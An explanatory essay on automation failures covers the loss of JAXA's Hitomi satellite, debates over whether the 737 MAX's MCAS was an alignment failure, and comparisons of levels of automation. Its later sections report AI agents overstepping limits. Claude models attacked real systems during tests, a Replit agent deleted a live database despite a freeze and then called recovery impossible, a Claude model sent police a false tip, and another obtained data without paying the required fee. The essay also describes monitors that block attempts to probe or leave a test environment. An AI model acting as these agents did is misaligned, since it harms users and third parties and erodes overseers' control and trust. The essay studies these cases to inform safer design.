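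Hitomi had been in orbit for five weeks when it was lost. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) had spent 31 billion yen (about $286 million) on it, according to Scientific American's *Software Error Doomed Japanese Hitomi Spacecraft*. The fullest account of the loss is JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), which gives all times in Japanese time.

### How a satellite controls its attitude

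A spacecraft's attitude is its orientation in space. Gyroscopes measure how fast the spacecraft is turning, and a computer adds up these measurements to track the attitude. Any constant error in the gyroscopes, called a bias, adds up too. If they read 0.01 degrees per second too high, the calculated attitude is wrong by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds.

A star tracker corrects this drift by working out the satellite's attitude from the positions of stars. It doesn't drift, but it gives readings less often and cannot work when the Earth blocks its view. Software called a Kalman filter compares the attitude calculated from the gyroscopes with the star tracker's, estimates the gyroscopes' bias from the difference, and subtracts it from later gyroscope readings.

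A motor turns the satellite by speeding up a heavy reaction wheel in one direction, which makes the satellite turn in the other. *The ASTRO-H X-ray Astronomy Satellite* (2014) lists four of these wheels, including one spare (ASTRO-H was Hitomi's name before launch). The wheels also absorb small outside disturbances, such as the Earth's gravity pulling slightly harder on the nearer end of the satellite. They do this by spinning faster, which stores angular momentum, and they can store only a limited amount.

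Magnetic torquers, which are electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, let the wheels slow down again. Thrusters, which are small rockets, can also turn the satellite, but they use up fuel, so Hitomi's software kept them for emergencies.

### A rotation that did not exist

Shortly after 03:00, Hitomi began a planned turn from the Crab Nebula to a distant galaxy. The Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 04:00. At about 04:10 the tracker locked on to some stars and the Kalman filter restarted.

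JAXA had set the filter to react strongly to the first star readings so that observations could resume quickly. The estimated bias therefore jumped after each turn, but further readings soon brought it back down. This time the star tracker lost its lock almost at once, and without new readings the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.

The software subtracted this false bias from the gyroscope readings and calculated that the satellite was rotating. It used the reaction wheels to cancel the supposed rotation, which made the stationary satellite turn at about 21.7 degrees per hour. That is far too fast for a telescope, since its aim would drift by about 43 times the width of the full Moon in an hour. But it is very slow for a machine, and a full turn would have taken more than 16 hours.

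By about 04:14 the star tracker was working again and measuring the true attitude. But the software ignored any star reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree, a rule meant to screen out occasional bad readings. The estimate was drifting from the true attitude at 21.7 degrees per hour, so it would be off by a degree after about 2.8 minutes. The star tracker had been out for up to four minutes, so the software rejected the correct reading and every later one as the gap grew.

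Hitomi's false figure came from the software that combined its sensor readings, and JAXA thought a gyroscope fault very unlikely. On Qantas 72, by contrast, the false data came from a faulty sensor unit.

JAXA had some warning of both problems. The star trackers had behaved abnormally 19 other times since launch, and in four of those cases the cause again seems to have been too few bright stars for the default settings. Engineers planned to adjust the settings after 26 March, and until then only one of the two trackers was in use. Reviewers had also discussed the temporary jump in the bias estimate at a design review. The conclusion of later discussions was that the filter needed no adjustment, although not every reviewer agreed.

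### How the wheels reached their limit

The magnetic torquers remove momentum from the wheels by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but without the satellite's correct attitude, the software could not direct that push properly. The wheels kept gaining momentum, and at the last contact before the break-up they held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to their limit of 120.

Soon afterwards, probably between 10:06 and 10:10, the reaction wheels passed their limit and the software switched to safe mode. Hitomi had a gentler version that used the wheels, but when overloaded wheels triggered safe mode, the software went straight to the version that used thrusters.

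In this version, the satellite first switches to backup equipment and uses its thrusters to stop any rotation faster than 0.08 degrees per second. It then searches for the Sun, points its solar panels at it, and waits. When safe mode began, Hitomi was turning at only 0.006 degrees per second, which was still harmless, so it mainly needed to face the Sun again.

### Six minus signs

The software used a table of 24 numbers to work out how long to fire each of four thrusters for a given turn. All of them should have been zero or positive, but six were negative.

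In JAXA's simplified example of the effect, the software must apply a push of 100 units in the negative direction around one axis, which requires thrusters 2 and 4. To save fuel, it subtracts the shortest of the four firing times from all of them, since firing all four for the same time would not turn the satellite.

| Thruster | Correct firing time | With the wrong signs | After subtracting the shortest time (−100) |
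|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

Thrusters 1 and 3 push the satellite in the positive direction, the opposite of the intended direction. Any attempt to slow a positive rotation therefore sped it up, so the software commanded more braking, which made the satellite spin faster still. The same thing happened around all three axes.

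JAXA calculated that the extending bench carrying some of the instruments would break when spinning at 90 to 125 degrees per second, depending on the axis, and the solar panels at about 150. It estimates that the satellite broke up at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after safe mode began. Ground telescopes later recorded a rotation every 5.2 seconds, or 69 degrees per second. On 28 April JAXA stopped trying to recover the satellite, having concluded that both solar panels had probably snapped off at the base.

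No data reached the ground after 10:04, so JAXA reconstructed these last steps by simulation. The explanation is still convincing because JAXA knew which faulty numbers it had sent to the satellite, and in the simulation those numbers made the satellite spin fast enough to break.

### How the wrong numbers reached the satellite

Extending Hitomi's bench changed how its mass was distributed, so it needed new control settings. On 25 February, three days before the upload, JAXA and a company supporting its operations decided to update the thruster settings to also match the thrusters' actual performance. The operating plans written before launch did not include this task.

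An operator at the company calculated the numbers with one software tool and typed them into another. The second tool needed positive values, but the operator did not know to remove the minus signs. The operator had used both tools before, though never for this job. Engineers had built the tools for their own use during development and had written no manual.

A simulation could have revealed the error before the upload. One operator asked another to run it, but only orally and without explaining that the new thruster settings needed checking. Nobody verified the result, and JAXA then ordered the upload without confirming that the company had done the check.

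The wrong settings were on board for 27 days before safe mode used them. A similar mistake in the reaction wheel settings would probably have shown up the next time the satellite turned to a new target. Emergency settings don't get tested this way in routine use, so they need more checking beforehand than settings used daily. JAXA criticised a way of working that let one mistake through, rather than blaming the operator alone, and noted that nobody can reduce human error to zero.

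### Six hours and three contacts

Scientific American reported in April 2016 that the thrusters had fired at about 04:10, which would have made the accident look like a matter of minutes. JAXA's final account puts this almost six hours later. In between, the satellite passed over ground stations in Spain and Australia three times:

| Contact | Drift since 04:10 | Sunlight on the panels | Time until safe mode (if at 10:06) |
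|---|---|---|---|
| 05:49–06:02, Spain | 36° | about 81% | 4 h 17 min |
| 07:31–07:44, Spain | 73° | none, in the Earth's shadow | 2 h 35 min |
| 09:52–10:04, Australia | 124° | none, facing away from the Sun | 14 min |

These drift and sunlight figures are for the start of each contact and assume a steady rotation of 21.7 degrees per hour, with panels that initially faced the Sun directly. They fit the satellite's own data well, since at the last contact the Sun was about 123 degrees from the direction the panels faced.

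The data from all three contacts showed that something was wrong with the satellite's attitude and that parts of the satellite were too hot or too cold. But JAXA was using the stations only to measure the satellite's distance, to check its satellite navigation receiver. On 17 March, nine days before the accident, JAXA had stopped monitoring the satellite's condition during these overseas contacts.

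JAXA's main station at Uchinoura, Japan, could not monitor the end of the turn, because its last contact with Hitomi ended at 03:13, nine minutes before the turn was due to finish. JAXA had first tried turns in full view of the station and then gradually allowed more of them out of contact. It later judged that it had treated Hitomi as a satellite in routine operation too soon, before the star tracker problems were solved.

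The accident was therefore slow enough for people to respond until its last half-hour. Someone who noticed the problem at 05:49 would have had more than four hours to diagnose it and two more contacts in which to act. They would first have had to arrange to send commands through a foreign station, because by then JAXA was sending commands only from Uchinoura.

Controllers might have struggled to diagnose the problem, because the software's attitude estimate would have looked normal. They would have had to notice the falling power or the rejected star readings. They might then naturally have ordered safe mode. The version that used the reaction wheels could have saved Hitomi, but the thruster version had wrong settings that nobody knew about and would probably have destroyed it sooner.

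After 10:04 nobody could have helped. When the next contact came, at 16:40, there was no signal.

### The sun sensor the software did not use

Hitomi had a sun sensor that did not depend on the faulty estimate. The software could have compared the sensor's reading with the Sun's calculated position, but JAXA had decided against using the sensor to trigger safe mode.

Hitomi's software checked the Sun's direction using its own calculated attitude instead of the Sun sensor. The sensor measured accurately only within 20 degrees, while Hitomi could point its panels up to 30 degrees away from the Sun during normal observations. Using the sensor might therefore have caused unnecessary activations that interrupted the telescope's work, which the project team wanted to avoid. But the software's check could not detect an error in the attitude, because both sides of the comparison contained the same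 error.

The designers also considered triggering safe mode automatically when the software had gone too long without a star tracker update, or when the Sun was more than 41 degrees off. They decided to leave such cases to ground controllers, who could see a count of missed updates in the satellite's data. But nobody properly explained this job to the controllers, and the operating schedule left them either out of contact with the satellite or not watching for the fault.

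At 21.7 degrees per hour, the satellite would have passed 30 degrees at about 05:33 and 41 degrees at about 06:03, so a limit at either angle would have triggered safe mode at least four hours earlier. In the better design that JAXA describes, a sun sensor with a wider view triggers the version of safe mode that uses the reaction wheels at 30 degrees. The switch to backup equipment clears the false bias, and the magnetic torquers can then reduce the momentum stored in the wheels. The thrusters never fire, so their wrong settings do no harm.

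A few needless interruptions would have been a small price for this, since a false alarm on Hitomi would mostly have cost observing time.

### What JAXA changed

JAXA drew three technical rules from the accident and checked its other satellites against them. Software should not keep rejecting a star tracker for long. When star readings are missing, it should use an independent measurement, such as the sun sensor or the power from the solar panels, to decide whether the attitude is wrong. Controllers should normally upload only settings that engineers verified before launch, and test any others on a simulator first.

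JAXA also changed how it ran projects. It found that Hitomi had detailed requirements for good observations but few for safety. One person had been responsible for both managing the project and producing scientific results. In future, different people would hold those two roles, contracts would spell out each company's responsibilities, and independent software checks would be compulsory.

The first big test of these reforms was Hitomi's replacement, the X-Ray Imaging and Spectroscopy Mission (XRISM), which JAXA launched with NASA in September 2023. 國中 and 前島 (2018) reported in *X線分光撮像衛星(XRISM)プロジェクト移行審査の結果について* that JAXA had appointed a separate project manager, lead scientist and lead engineer. It had also settled the division of work with its contractors and decided to use no newly developed components. Hitomi's star trackers and magnetic torquers had both been new designs.

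Tashiro, Maejima and colleagues (2020), in *Status of x-ray imaging and spectroscopy mission (XRISM)*, describe the technical changes:

| Hitomi | XRISM |
|---|---|
| two star trackers, one in use | three star trackers |
| sun sensor accurate within 20°, not used to trigger safe mode | sun sensor accurate within 64°, compared with the calculated attitude |
| wrong thruster settings accepted | software rejects settings that are mathematically inconsistent |
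| thrusters kept firing as the spin increased | software cuts off the thrusters at high spin rates |
| about 15 hours a day without ground support | more ground stations, with software that alerts staff to abnormal data |

XRISM also has no extending bench, so it avoids the kind of change in mass distribution that led to Hitomi's new settings. JAXA gave up the high-energy X-ray instruments that used the bench, which limited the science XRISM could do.

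With the extra stations, the designers expected ground staff to respond within one 96-minute orbit, or two at worst. On Hitomi's timeline, two orbits after 04:10 would have been 07:22, still more than two and a half hours before the thrusters fired. *X-Ray Imaging and Spectroscopy Mission* (Tashiro, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) confirms that XRISM flew with the thruster cut-off and the added stations, though the stations cover most, but not all, of the remaining orbits. The cut-off prevents the satellite from spinning itself apart and gives controllers time to help, but the software then has no other way to control the satellite, so only commands from the ground can save it.

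XRISM had changed attitude about 420 times by the end of July 2026, according to 藤本 and 渡辺 (2026), in *X線分光撮像衛星（XRISM）の運用状況について*. Its fault protection had not intervened and it had not entered safe mode since regular observations began. This is good evidence that the normal controls work and that the stricter checks do not cause constant interruptions. It is much weaker evidence that safe mode works, because the satellite has not needed it in that time.

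The reforms to design reviews have a weaker record. A protective valve in front of XRISM's main instrument has failed to open and blocks low-energy X-rays. JAXA has extended the mission to March 2030, partly to make up for the lost observations. The fault is unrelated to attitude control, but a government subcommittee found that JAXA could have caught it during design or development, and that the proposed measures to prevent a repeat were inadequate, as JAXA (2026) acknowledged.

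One idea for freeing the valve is to warm it to between 10 and 25 °C by keeping one side of XRISM turned towards the Earth. 藤本 and 渡辺 call this high-risk and warn that controllers would have to switch off the automatic fault protection to hold the satellite in that position. JAXA expects to spend about two and a half years testing this and other methods before it decides with NASA and the European Space Agency whether to try again.

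## AI agents, and whether the 737 MAX was an alignment failure

Six sign errors are enough to explain why Hitomi spun itself apart, so nobody needs to ask what its software was trying to do. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, ask that question constantly because many of the systems they study learn their behaviour from data and choose their own steps. Some of them have asked it about the Boeing 737 MAX, and they disagree about the answer. Some call MCAS, the software that kept pushing the aircraft's nose down, a failure of corrigibility, meaning it resisted its operators' corrections. Others call it an aligned system that killed people because its information was wrong.

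The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what engineers should fix. Better sensors help when a machine acts on wrong data, but they do little if it would have done the same thing with perfect data.

### Did MCAS resist correction?

A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or shut it down, and doesn't obstruct or deceive them while they try. Alignment researchers worry about corrigibility because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. One proposed remedy is to make the system uncertain about what people want. It can then treat an attempt to shut it down as evidence that it is doing the wrong thing, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown.

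Those who call MCAS incorrigible compare it with a car's cruise control, which switches off when the driver touches the brake. Pressing the accelerator only overrides cruise control temporarily, and the car returns to its set speed when the driver lets go. The pilots' thumb switches interrupted MCAS in a similar way, and it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. The pilots of Lion Air 610 corrected it at least 34 times but never turned it off.

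But MCAS had no goal of staying in control, and it did not represent the pilots as people who might stop it. The cutout switches stopped it, and it did nothing to keep pilots from using them or to restore the motor's power afterwards. Even people who make the corrigibility argument concede that the term originally concerned programmers rather than pilots, and that MCAS would not have resisted a software update. Boeing later rewrote the software.

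In the strict sense, then, MCAS was corrigible. But for a pilot, a timer that undoes each correction is about as hard to deal with as a machine that undoes it on purpose. MCAS's designers made it hard to correct by disabling the older protection that let a pilot stop nose-down trim by pulling back, and by treating a press of the thumb switch as a reset rather than as evidence. One correction might mean only that the pilot wanted slightly different trim, but a dozen in a row almost certainly meant that something was wrong. The designers of Auto GCAS on the F-16 did treat the pilot's behaviour as evidence.

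Whether a system repeats an action because of a timer or a purpose matters most for how to fix it. Boeing could fix the repetition by having MCAS act once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack. If a system resisted correction in pursuit of a goal, a similar rule might remove only one of several ways it could resist.

Automation that yields to its operator can also be dangerous. In 1994 a pilot of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 let his teenage son sit at the controls with the autopilot on. The boy pressed on the control wheel long enough that the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft's roll. Only a light showed the change, and the pilots did not notice it in time. The plane crashed, killing all 75 people on board. The autopilot had yielded to human input as designed, but the input came from the wrong person, and the crew didn't know they were now controlling the roll themselves.

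### Was it aligned but misinformed?

The opposing argument is that alignment alone can't make an AI system safe. It relies on a definition associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. A system is safe if it doesn't hurt anyone. The argument uses the 737 MAX as a counterexample to the common assumption that aligned systems must be safe because operators rarely want anyone hurt. MCAS received data showing the nose too high and lowered it, as it was designed to do. On this view, the software was aligned, but the vane gave it wrong data and 346 people died.

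The conclusion that aligned systems can kill people seems right, but MCAS is an awkward example of it. One objection is that MCAS was not AI. Defenders reply that Boeing could have built the same function with a neural network. That is true but doesn't help much, because the definition of alignment depends on what a system is *trying* to do, and MCAS, a short list of conditions and a motor command, wasn't trying to do anything. If MCAS counts as aligned merely because it worked as built, so does a car whose brakes work, and the conclusion is obvious.

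Another objection is that if the system includes the vane, it plainly didn't do what Boeing wanted. Defenders accept this but say their claim covers only the software. Critics also argue that even the software failed to do what its designers wanted, because Boeing would have wanted MCAS to ignore a false reading. Defenders reply that this confuses trying to do what the designers wanted with succeeding, and that success is a matter of safety rather than alignment.

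Some alignment researchers separate what a system is trying to do from whether it is competent enough to do it, including in conditions unlike those it was designed or trained for. MCAS fits this scheme better, as a failure of competence.

The second vane gave a correct reading throughout, but MCAS didn't use it, so its bad information wasn't simply bad luck. "What the operator wants" is also ambiguous about which operator it means. Boeing's engineers wanted the MAX to handle like the older 737, while the pilots wanted to stop the dive. Under a definition that considers only the designers' intentions, a machine would count as aligned even if it ignored everyone on board.

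### Misaligned autonomy

*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) treats the 737 MAX and Tesla's Autopilot as cases of misaligned autonomy. It defines alignment as "the fidelity of an entity's behavior to an intended goal." MCAS was misaligned by this definition because of how it behaved, whatever goal people attribute to the software. Much of the apparent disagreement with the "aligned but misinformed" camp comes from the two sides defining alignment differently.

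The label "alignment failure" is useful because it draws attention to the relation between machine and crew. Tallam groups the single sensor with the poor training, the heavy forces on the controls and the mismatch between the software's timing and the pilots', whereas a list of broken parts would contain only the vane. The label also applies to Autopilot, where, by this account, some drivers tried to take back control too late to make a difference.

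The alignment framing explains much less about the mechanism. The paper attributes some of the failure to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but pursues it wrongly in new situations. MCAS was not trained and learned no goal. Tallam elsewhere calls it "a static rule-based system," which belongs at level 0 on the paper's own scale of AI agency. The paper also states that MCAS did not account for standard pilot response times. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately, which is a different mistake and probably a more common one.

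The same problem affects the proposed remedy. Tallam concludes that fixed, rule-based designs fail when conditions change, and that such systems need more sensors and the ability to learn from corrections in real time. More sensors did help the MAX, but the rest of Boeing's repair was more fixed rules, and Auto GCAS also saves pilots with fixed rules. Flight control software that rewrote itself during a dive would also be very hard to certify.

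### Changing the information and watching what happens

A more practical way to tell a misinformed system from a misaligned one is to correct the information and see whether the behaviour changes. If MCAS had received the true angle of attack on the two fatal flights, it would have done nothing. The engine protection on the cruise ship Viking Sky had correct readings and stopped the engines anyway, so the problem was what its designers had designed it to protect.

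With AI agents, researchers can run this experiment directly. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. At first this looks like a problem of bad information, because the models seem to have mistaken real systems for part of an exercise.

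In a follow-up assessment that September, Anthropic edited a transcript to give stronger hints that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive action, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Bad information therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, though narrow, since the models never stopped working on the exercises and in some cases tried to end the task. The model may still have been somewhat confused, since the hints were stronger but not conclusive, but there is no equivalent result for MCAS.

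### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also told it to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). The project was under what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze," meant to prevent any change to the live system.

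The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A database can usually delete a few thousand records in well under a second, so Lemkin had no realistic chance of stopping the command once it was running. He could only have prevented the deletion or repaired the damage afterwards.

The repair nearly went wrong too, because the agent's output described recovery as impossible. Jack Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he had no ability to roll back, but it also reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, which fits Vanlightly's version better. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory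 guide described a rollback that included database changes, at least for the development environment, where programmers build and test software before release.

Lemkin relied on the agent for information about damage it had done. Hitomi's controllers would have had a similar problem if they had trusted the satellite's attitude estimate. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data, which would have made the deletion harder to notice. Many news stories quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked," but this is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its actions whether or not the account is true.

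Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Masad confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which he called "unacceptable" and said "should never be possible." It was possible because Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction that the agent had to follow, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete everything. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX, by contrast, removed power from the motor, so they worked regardless of what the software commanded.

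### The false police tip

The agent in the Replit case broke an explicit instruction, but a year later another agent did harm that its instructions did not rule out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of behaviour that the company had not intended, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

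Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) is the fullest retelling of that incident. In an automated test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

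One of the pages concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, though the site contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on Saturday, 18 July.

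The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic says it told the police on 8 October, though the police give the date as 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

Almost all of that delay was in detection. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reported that weekend that the White House was requiring AI companies to report security incidents. Such a requirement might have shortened the last nine or ten days, but it could not have shortened the 72 before them, when nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. The test run may well have looked like a success, since the model had found a page, invented a task and completed it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce,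 an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent checks.

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. The model did roughly what its instructions asked, and the people who wrote them hadn't thought of a murder inquiry. If Anthropic is right, the model was neither resisting correction nor acting on bad information about the world. Wiener's warning that we should be sure of the purpose we put into a fast machine fits this case better than it fits MCAS.

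Most of the other behaviour in the report is closer to the corrigibility worry. Claude meets an obstacle and works around it instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence." During one researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 got data from a state agency without paying the required fee. In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. After a correction, MCAS only repeated the same command, but an agent can look for another way to reach the same end, so blocking one action is a weaker remedy than it was for Boeing.

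Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents. That seems fair for the tip, but its impact was small partly by luck. Someone else's spam filter stopped the tip, and the same model could have written a more convincing one.

### More possible actions, but more time

MCAS could move one surface in one direction, then move it back. Its designers could in principle have worked through every combination of sensor reading and pilot response, and the Airbus engineers could have done nearly the same for the A330's filter. Nobody can do this for an agent operating on arbitrary web pages, where each form allows a different action with its own consequences. Anthropic's list of prohibitions was sensible, but during an ordinary task the model still found a harmful action that the list did not cover.

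Operators of software agents can often delay an action, an option that pilots lack. Holding back a stall protection for two seconds can cause a crash, but a tip about an old murder can wait until Monday morning without harming anyone. An operator can hold an action for a set time, or have the agent make its changes on a copy so that a person can compare it with the original before anything goes live. Either measure gives people more time to respond. For some agents, such as one defending a network during an attack, waiting can do harm, much as it does in flight.

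People can't check everything, however. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, an hour of the agent's work requires 100 minutes of review. If software holds only one action in 20 for review, the reviewer has ten to check, which takes five minutes. This works only if the software picks the right ten. If Anthropic had based such a filter on the prohibitions it gave Claude, the filter would probably have let the police form through without review.

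Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a working filter of this kind for a narrower problem. The filter watches for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Since the police incident, Anthropic has built more tools, which blocked every case in its October report when it tried them. It already knew about those cases, so the result shows little about how the tools would handle an unexpected one. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, because it also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. It also acknowledged that training models to behave well is not yet enough by itself.

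An action is easiest to undo when everything it affected belongs to the operator, but even then the recovery may be incomplete. Restoring a six-hour-old backup loses six hours of new records and doesn't reverse anything customers have already done based on the wrong data. Once an action reaches another organisation, the agent's operator can usually only ask for help. Anthropic could not withdraw the tip from the police website, and if a detective had spent a week on it, that week would have been lost.

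The same would apply to software that an agent released to the public. If the software turned out to be harmful, the operator could take it down but could not reverse what it had already done on other people's machines.

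## Design responses compared

People had less than two seconds to respond on Qantas 72 and nearly six hours with Hitomi, but nobody prevented the harm in either case.

| Case | Response window | What the automation sensed | Authority | Override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | minutes, with new commands every few seconds | false angle of attack from one vane | stabiliser, up to 2.5° per command, repeatedly | thumb switches paused it, cutout switches stopped it | two crashes, 346 deaths |
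| Qantas 72 | under 2 seconds | false spikes in angle of attack | 10° of elevator | none until the command faded | at least 119 injured |
| F-16 Auto GCAS | pilot has 0.8 seconds or less left to avoid the ground | a path into terrain, correctly | rolls upright and pulls 5 g | pilot can cancel the pull or add to it | at least 13 pilots saved |
| Viking Sky | about 40 minutes after the blackout | low oil pressure, correctly | stops each engine | none reported | near grounding, 19 injured |
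| Dali | 6 seconds to keep the engine, about 4 minutes to miss the pier | loss of cooling-water pressure, correctly | stops the only main engine | cancel button in the wheelhouse | bridge collapse, 6 deaths |
| Challenger | about 30 seconds | false turbine temperatures | shuts an engine down for good | cockpit switch | reached orbit |
| Hitomi | nearly 6 hours | a rotation that did not exist | reaction wheels, then thrusters | commands from the ground during contacts | satellite lost |
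| Replit agent | probably under a second | unclear | can delete the live database | an instruction not to change anything | data deleted, later restored |
| Claude's police tip | none once sent | a web form for tips | can submit forms | none once sent | spam filter caught the tip |

The automation on the 737 MAX, Qantas 72, Challenger and Hitomi acted on false data, so better sensing or checking could have helped. It would not have helped the two ships, whose engine readings were correct. Having more time did not guarantee a better result. Challenger's controllers had half a minute but were watching the right temperatures, and they did better than Hitomi's controllers, who had most of a morning but were not watching the spacecraft.

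### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranked automation by how much of a decision the computer takes over. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it acts only with the person's approval, and at level 6 it gives them a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 it acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in whether it informs the person afterwards, up to level 10, where it ignores the person altogether.

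The scale gives designers a common vocabulary, but it doesn't account for how long operators have to respond. The cooling-water shutdown on Dali was roughly a level 6 system, since an officer could veto it within six seconds, but a software agent that holds its changes overnight in case someone objects would also be at level 6. MCAS fits the scale badly because it had features of different levels. It gave pilots no information about what it was doing, which puts it near the top, but it stopped when they pressed a thumb switch, which a level 10 system would not do.

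Sheridan and two colleagues later divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A ground proximity warning system automates the early stages and leaves the pilot to pull up, whereas Auto GCAS automates all four.

The best evidence on levels of automation comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared them. Johnson (2025) cites it as showing that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from a failure. The harm seemed most likely when designers went from automating the analysis to automating the choice of action. These experiments broadly support Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people would be badly placed to take over from reliable automation.

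Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They regard the behaviour of these systems as essentially unpredictable, and prefer to draw design principles from observing them. The Viking Sky case supports their caution. Nobody could have predicted from the level of its engine protection that the crew would distrust the oil sensors, lower the alarm thresholds and then face a thousand alarms in ten seconds.

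### Sharing a task or trading it

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control, where the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. Automatic emergency braking is an example of trading control, because the computer takes over the braking and then returns it to the driver.

Some lane-keeping systems use haptic shared control, in which a motor applies a small force to the steering wheel towards the path the computer has calculated. The driver can go along with this force or push against it. This shortens the intervention time because the driver already has their hands on the wheel and feels the correction as it begins.

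In one driving simulator experiment, the steering automation failed without warning just before a curve. All the drivers who had handed over the steering left the road, while those who had been sharing it with the automation stayed in their lane. The benefits in ordinary driving are much smaller. Drivers on a narrow simulated road strayed from the middle of the lane by an average of 7.4 centimetres with shared steering and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with shared steering, at about 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have offset some of the safety benefit.

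When control is shared, the person's mistakes can also undermine the machine's response. In another simulator, researchers compared ways of steering around a pedestrian in an emergency. Suppose the automation steers correctly in 99 per cent of such emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest. Their results then imply about 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control using a strong force, and 228 if it uses a weak force. Many drivers didn't steer enough when the force was weak.

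Those figures depend heavily on the assumed 99 per cent. Sharing control makes more sense when the automation often meets situations it cannot handle, and when a person can feel the problem and correct it in time. On Qantas 72, the captain could not have done so in under two seconds. A force on the controls is also useful only if people can tell what it means. On the 737 MAX, the pilots and the software were controlling the aircraft's pitch at the same time through different surfaces, but the pilots could feel only a heavy column.

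### Inagaki's case for machines that take over

A common principle in aviation is that the human must have final authority over the automation. Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studies risk engineering at the University of Tsukuba, has long argued for exceptions. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) make the argument in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* with two examples from driving. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing. In the other, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind.

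For the first example, they compare a warning with automatic braking. Let *d* be the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *m* the chance that it correctly detects that the driver isn't braking, and *w* the chance that a warned driver brakes in time. The chances of preventing the crash are then

warning: *d* × *m* × *w*

automatic braking: *d* × *m*.

If *d* is 0.95, *m* is 0.98 and *w* is 0.7 (invented figures), the warning prevents about 65 per cent of crashes and automatic braking prevents about 93 per cent. Since *w* cannot be more than 1, the warning can never prevent more crashes than automatic braking.

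Analysts in Japan examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that about 38 per cent of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. Inagaki and two colleagues also tested both kinds of help in a driving simulator and found that warnings prevented fewer crashes because drivers sometimes ignored them.

The mathematical result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that the brakes always work once the computer decides to use them. In the model, a false warning and false braking are also equally likely. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that false braking is worse because another car may hit the braking car from behind, but they do not calculate how many such crashes would cancel out the benefit. The simulator experiment could not provide that number either, because its computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Their argument shows that a rule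 of permanent human authority will lead to some deaths, but giving authority to any particular system still has to be justified for that system.

In the lane-change example, the computer has to stop the driver from changing lanes. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, whereas soft protection stiffens the wheel but lets the driver turn it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents more crashes if the computer is right. In the simulator, however, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want.

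This may partly explain why pilots have accepted Auto GCAS, which acts when they haven't. The hard stall protection on Qantas 72 briefly made the captain's correct response useless.
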